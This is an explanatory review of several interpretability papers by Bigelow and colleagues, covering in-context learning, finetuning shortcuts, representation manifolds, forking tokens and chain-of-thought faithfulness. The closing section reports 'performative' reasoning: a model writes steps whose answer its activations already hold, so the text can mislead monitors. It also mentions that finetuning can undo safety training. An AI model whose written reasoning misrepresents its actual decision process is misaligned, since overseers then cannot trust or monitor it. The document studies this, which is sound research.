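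Newer models can do much better if they reason in writing before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models an invented protein-classification task, with the prior and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, recent open models were almost exact on the simple version. On a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal agent only when it also ran code. But Bigelow's equation describes updating within the activations, not working through Bayes' rule in text, so these results do not show that the hidden process is Bayesian. The equation has not yet been tested on models that reason before answering.

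### How the results bear on the agenda's questions

Neither paper discusses the agenda's eight research questions, so any match between them and Bigelow's results is an outside comparison.

Bigelow's experiments most closely match the agenda's request for simplified settings that are more realistic than linear regression. Coin flips and personas are both simple enough for exact measurement, and researchers can use them to test language models trained on ordinary text. The coin-flip paper also compares ICL with human judgments of randomness and children's sudden insights, which bears on how ICL resembles other kinds of learning. It does not cover learning from feedback or explanations, which the agenda mentions.

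The results are less informative about which learning algorithm a model runs. The equation describes only how behaviour changes with the prompt. Belief updating seems like task inference, because the persona is a concept the model already learned in training, but a built-in optimizer could produce the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out the inference. Steering works mainly in one layer, which gives interpretability researchers a place to look, but this finding is far from the general account that the agenda calls for.

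The agenda also asks how pretraining and finetuning affect ICL, and whether developers could use those effects to control how strong ICL is. Steering offers some control, but it acts on a model that is already trained, and it shifts the tipping point without reducing the weight the model gives to the examples. Neither study trained models on different data or compared architectures systematically, so they don't address which properties of text produce ICL or which functions a prompt can make a model imitate.

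## How does Bigelow's other research bear on the agenda's remaining challenges?

Five more papers by Bigelow and colleagues bear on three of the agenda's other challenges: finetuning, interpretability and evaluation. Bigelow led only one of them, *Forking Paths*. The agenda almost certainly cites one of the five in discussing finetuning, but the other connections come from outside the agenda.

### Finetuning and shortcuts

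Developers finetune a model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) largely to make it safer and more helpful. Anwar and colleagues ask how much finetuning changes what the model learned in pretraining. Several studies suggest that it changes little and only adds a "thin wrapper". A little further training can undo the safety training, and a model that seems to have forgotten a task can quickly regain the ability to do it.

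*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* offers a possible explanation, based on image classifiers. Lubana led the work and, according to the paper's note on contributions, Bigelow co-led the implementation and evaluation.

Two networks can label photos of planes equally well, one by recognizing the plane's shape and the other by recognizing the sky behind it. Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanism by the changes that don't affect its performance. If changing the background doesn't increase a network's loss, the network is *invariant* to the background. Two networks have similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same set of changes.

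The paper connects this idea to the geometry of the weights. If two trained networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂, every point on the straight line between them is also a network:

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂, with *t* going from 0 to 1.

The two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the loss along this line never rises above the matching weighted average of the losses at its ends; if it does, there is a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that the networks use different mechanisms if there is a barrier that can't be removed by reordering the neurons, which doesn't change what a network computes. They show that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. The line has to be straight, because they also found curved paths of low loss between networks with different mechanisms.

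Ordinary finetuning often leaves no barrier between a network's old and new weights, which suggests that its mechanism hasn't changed. This inference assumes that networks with no barrier between them have similar mechanisms, which is the converse of the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues note exceptions, though mainly theoretical ones.

Their experiments give more direct evidence. In one, the team added a small box to 60% of the training images in a ten-class dataset, with the box's position indicating the image's class. They trained a network on these images, then finetuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The finetuned network labelled 75.7% of new box-free images correctly, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong. But when the team kept the box and swapped the picture behind it, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

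Lubana and colleagues also designed a finetuning method that creates a barrier. It adds two terms to the usual loss. One raises the loss, up to a limit, at random points on the line between the old and new weights. The other brings the network's average internal representation of each class with the box closer to its average without the box. The method reduced the 83.4% to 8.8%, about chance level, and accuracy on box-free images barely fell. It worked less well on a 100-class dataset, where the network still followed the shortcut 46% of the time when 90% of the original training images had contained it.

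The agenda's section on finetuning cites "Lubana et al., 2023" three times: for the thin-wrapper idea, for the claim that finetuned models stay in a region of the loss landscape that pretraining determined, and as a possible basis for finetuning methods that generalize better. The text gives only a name and a year, but the description closely fits *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, which Bigelow coauthored. The agenda therefore probably cites this paper as well as the coin-flip paper, on which Bigelow is first author.

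The main limitation, as Anwar and colleagues point out, is that the evidence comes from vision models and fairly small language models finetuned for specific tasks, so it may not apply to LLMs. The new method also needs examples with and without the shortcut, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is. It wouldn't help with undesirable capabilities that nobody has discovered, which the agenda lists as a separate problem.

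### Are concepts straight lines?

Many interpretability methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The agenda mentions evidence that some concepts aren't represented this way, and lists the extent to which models encode concepts linearly as an open question. Bigelow's equation for personas and steering relied on the same assumption.

*The Shape of Beliefs*, led by Raphaël Sarfati with Bigelow as second of nine authors, tests the assumption on a quantity that researchers can control exactly. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew each list from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve.

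The team then compared the model's activations for lists with different means. As the mean increased from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations formed a smooth curve. They would have formed a straight line if the model encoded the mean as a single direction. Changing the standard deviation produced a second curve. A curved set of activations like this is called a *representation manifold*.

A curve can look straight over a short distance, which helps explain why linear methods often work. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the mean. Accuracy was 87% in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the curve. Linear probes can therefore read the concept even though its overall shape is not linear, which answers the agenda's question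 at least for this quantity.

The curve matters for activation steering. Suppose a developer wants to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. A standard steering vector runs in a straight line from the average activations for 300 to those for 700, so the developer would go halfway along it. But the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve usually isn't on the curve. In Llama, steering in a straight line brought the mean to 500 but made the standard deviation much too large. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. A similar method based on the probes also worked, but only over part of the range.

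Steering a model away from one trait could therefore unintentionally change another. Leaving the curve might also explain why Bigelow's persona equation failed under very strong steering, though this is speculation.

The same paper shows how the model's estimate moves when the evidence changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the team switched to a mean of 700. The model's mean adjusted quickly, while its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to settle. A simple average of all the numbers would have reached only 392 after 300 new ones. The model's quicker adjustment fits the finding of Gupta and colleagues that models give more weight to recent evidence.

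An independent reproduction recovered the curves, the response to the switch and the advantage of steering along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues also reported that they could closely predict the probe for one mean from the probes for neighbouring means, but the match was much weaker in the reproduction, even with their own code. A reported drop in the probes' complexity at the last layer disappeared when the reproduction used a different training procedure. Neither problem undermines the result on steering.

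A bigger limitation is that the experiments cover only numbers. A mean varies continuously and has a known true value, which makes its curve easy to find. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a curve is harder in ordinary language, so we don't yet know whether a trait such as honesty has a comparable one.

### One token away from a different answer

The agenda's challenge on evaluation includes *prompt sensitivity*, the problem that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's score. In *Forking Paths*, Bigelow and colleagues studied the related problem that the same prompt can lead to different answers because the software picks each token at random. They call a token a *forking token* if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They warn that this could make safety tests brittle, but they don't refer to the agenda's discussion of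 evaluation.

The method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers a question step by step. This answer is the base path.
2. At each position in the answer, the researchers try each alternative token that had at least a 5% chance, and have the model complete the text 30 times from there.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each completion.
4. The researchers combine the results into a probability for each final answer at each position.

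The combination in the last step is

*o*ₜ = Σ *p*(*w*) *o*ₜ,*w*.

Here *p*(*w*) is the chance of token *w* at position *t*, and *o*ₜ,*w* is the distribution of final answers if the model writes *w*. A statistical model then detects any positions where *o*ₜ changes suddenly.

One question required the model to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress, Mia Sara, which made the wrong answer almost certain. Measured at the last token, the model was about 100% confident in an answer that had a probability of only about 40% at the start. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9, but then wrote 9.8. For the first digit, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. Some forking tokens looked trivial, such as an opening bracket before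 an unnecessary detail.

The team analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They also calculated a *survival* rate, the chance that a new run would avoid every token that greatly changes the distribution of answers. If *h*ₜ is the chance of such a token at position *t*, survival is the product of (1 − *h*ₜ) over all positions. (The paper prints 1 minus the product of the *h*ₜ, apparently by mistake, since that value could never fall as the text gets longer.) Even a 1.5% risk at each of 100 tokens leaves a survival rate of only 22%.

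| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 33% |
| Open-ended maths | 27% | 18% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 20% |

There are two reasons to treat the survival figures with some caution. In the coin task, no answer had a sudden change, yet average survival was only 20%. The researchers also weighted each completion by its probability. If the completions were ordinary random samples, likely ones already appeared more often, so the weighting counted their likelihood twice. That would let a few completions dominate and could make the changes look sharper than they were.

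The examples still show that a single run can be a poor guide to what a model might do. A tester can discover this with less compute by running the same prompt many times, whereas the forking analysis uses about a million tokens per answer. But the forking analysis shows where the answer changed, which could help developers intervene at the right point. Bigelow and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2025. It covers only GPT-3.5, which is now old. Newer reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, so one bad token may affect their answers less.

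The paper also suggests that one new word in a model's own answer may make a different latent concept the most likely one, just as one more flip in the prompt could in the coin-flip experiments.

### Do a model's activations register the alternatives?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for a way to detect forks with less computation. Bigelow is the last of the four authors, though the programme for a July 2025 workshop where they had presented the work lists him second.

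They first tested whether they could steer Llama 3.2 3B towards a different answer partway through its reasoning. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across positions in this example, the success of steering correlated with the probability of the right answer without steering (0.57). For developers, this suggests that the timing of an intervention matters as well as its strength, though the steering experiments covered only four questions.

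The second experiment used probes to predict the whole distribution of final answers from Llama's activations at a single token. The average error over ten maths questions was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Probes that used the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, on the same text had an error of 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available from the text alone, but Llama's activations seemed to contain additional information.

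That interpretation assumes that both models process the text equally well, but Gemma is smaller and might just process it less well. The test also used held-out tokens from the same ten answers, and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same distribution of outcomes. Predicting forks in a new answer would be a harder test.

### Can people trust the reasoning a model writes?

If a model's activations contain information that its text doesn't, reading the text may not be enough to monitor the model. The agenda raises this concern about chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes before its answer. Experiments had shown that a user's hint could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that editing the reasoning sometimes had no effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues ask why written reasoning can be unfaithful even though it often improves performance.

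*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), on which Bigelow is the fifth of eight authors, gives part of an answer. The team studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, the team tried to predict the model's final answer by probing its activations, making it answer immediately, and asking another LLM to read the text so far.

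On MMLU, the first two methods often found the answer long before the reader could. In one example, the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. A score of 0 means that they rose together, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA.

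This suggests why reasoning can help and still mislead. The model needs the intermediate steps to answer hard questions, but it can produce the same kind of text on easy ones without needing it. The team's early-stopping results support this. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

The pattern was weaker in GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU but still 0.227 on GPQA, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Boppana and colleagues also argue that the usual training rewards correct answers and not clear communication, so nothing pushes a model to state its answer early. They did not test this by training models differently, and the study doesn't show whether human feedback makes reasoning less faithful, which is another question in the agenda.

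The agenda gives compression as one expected cause of unfaithfulness, because a model might leave out important steps to keep its explanation readable. In these examples, the explanation was much longer than necessary and still left out the most useful fact, that the answer was already predictable.

Moments when a model backtracks or reconsiders may be more trustworthy. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" when the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the results are less clear-cut. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, such moments made up 2% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout and 4.5% otherwise. They also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, so a monitor that treated every "wait" as a real change of mind would often be wrong.

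*Reasoning Theater* seems to conflict with *Forking Paths*, in which a single word could decide the answer. Both studies used versions of MMLU. GPT-3.5 had a sudden change in 43% of its answers, while the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 41% of DeepSeek-R1's. This is most likely because the two models differ in ability. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could usually identify the final answer earlier in larger models, which can recall more facts without working them out. If so, the same test question can require repeated runs for a weaker model whose answer is still undecided, and checks on the activations of a stronger one whose answer is settled before it starts writing.
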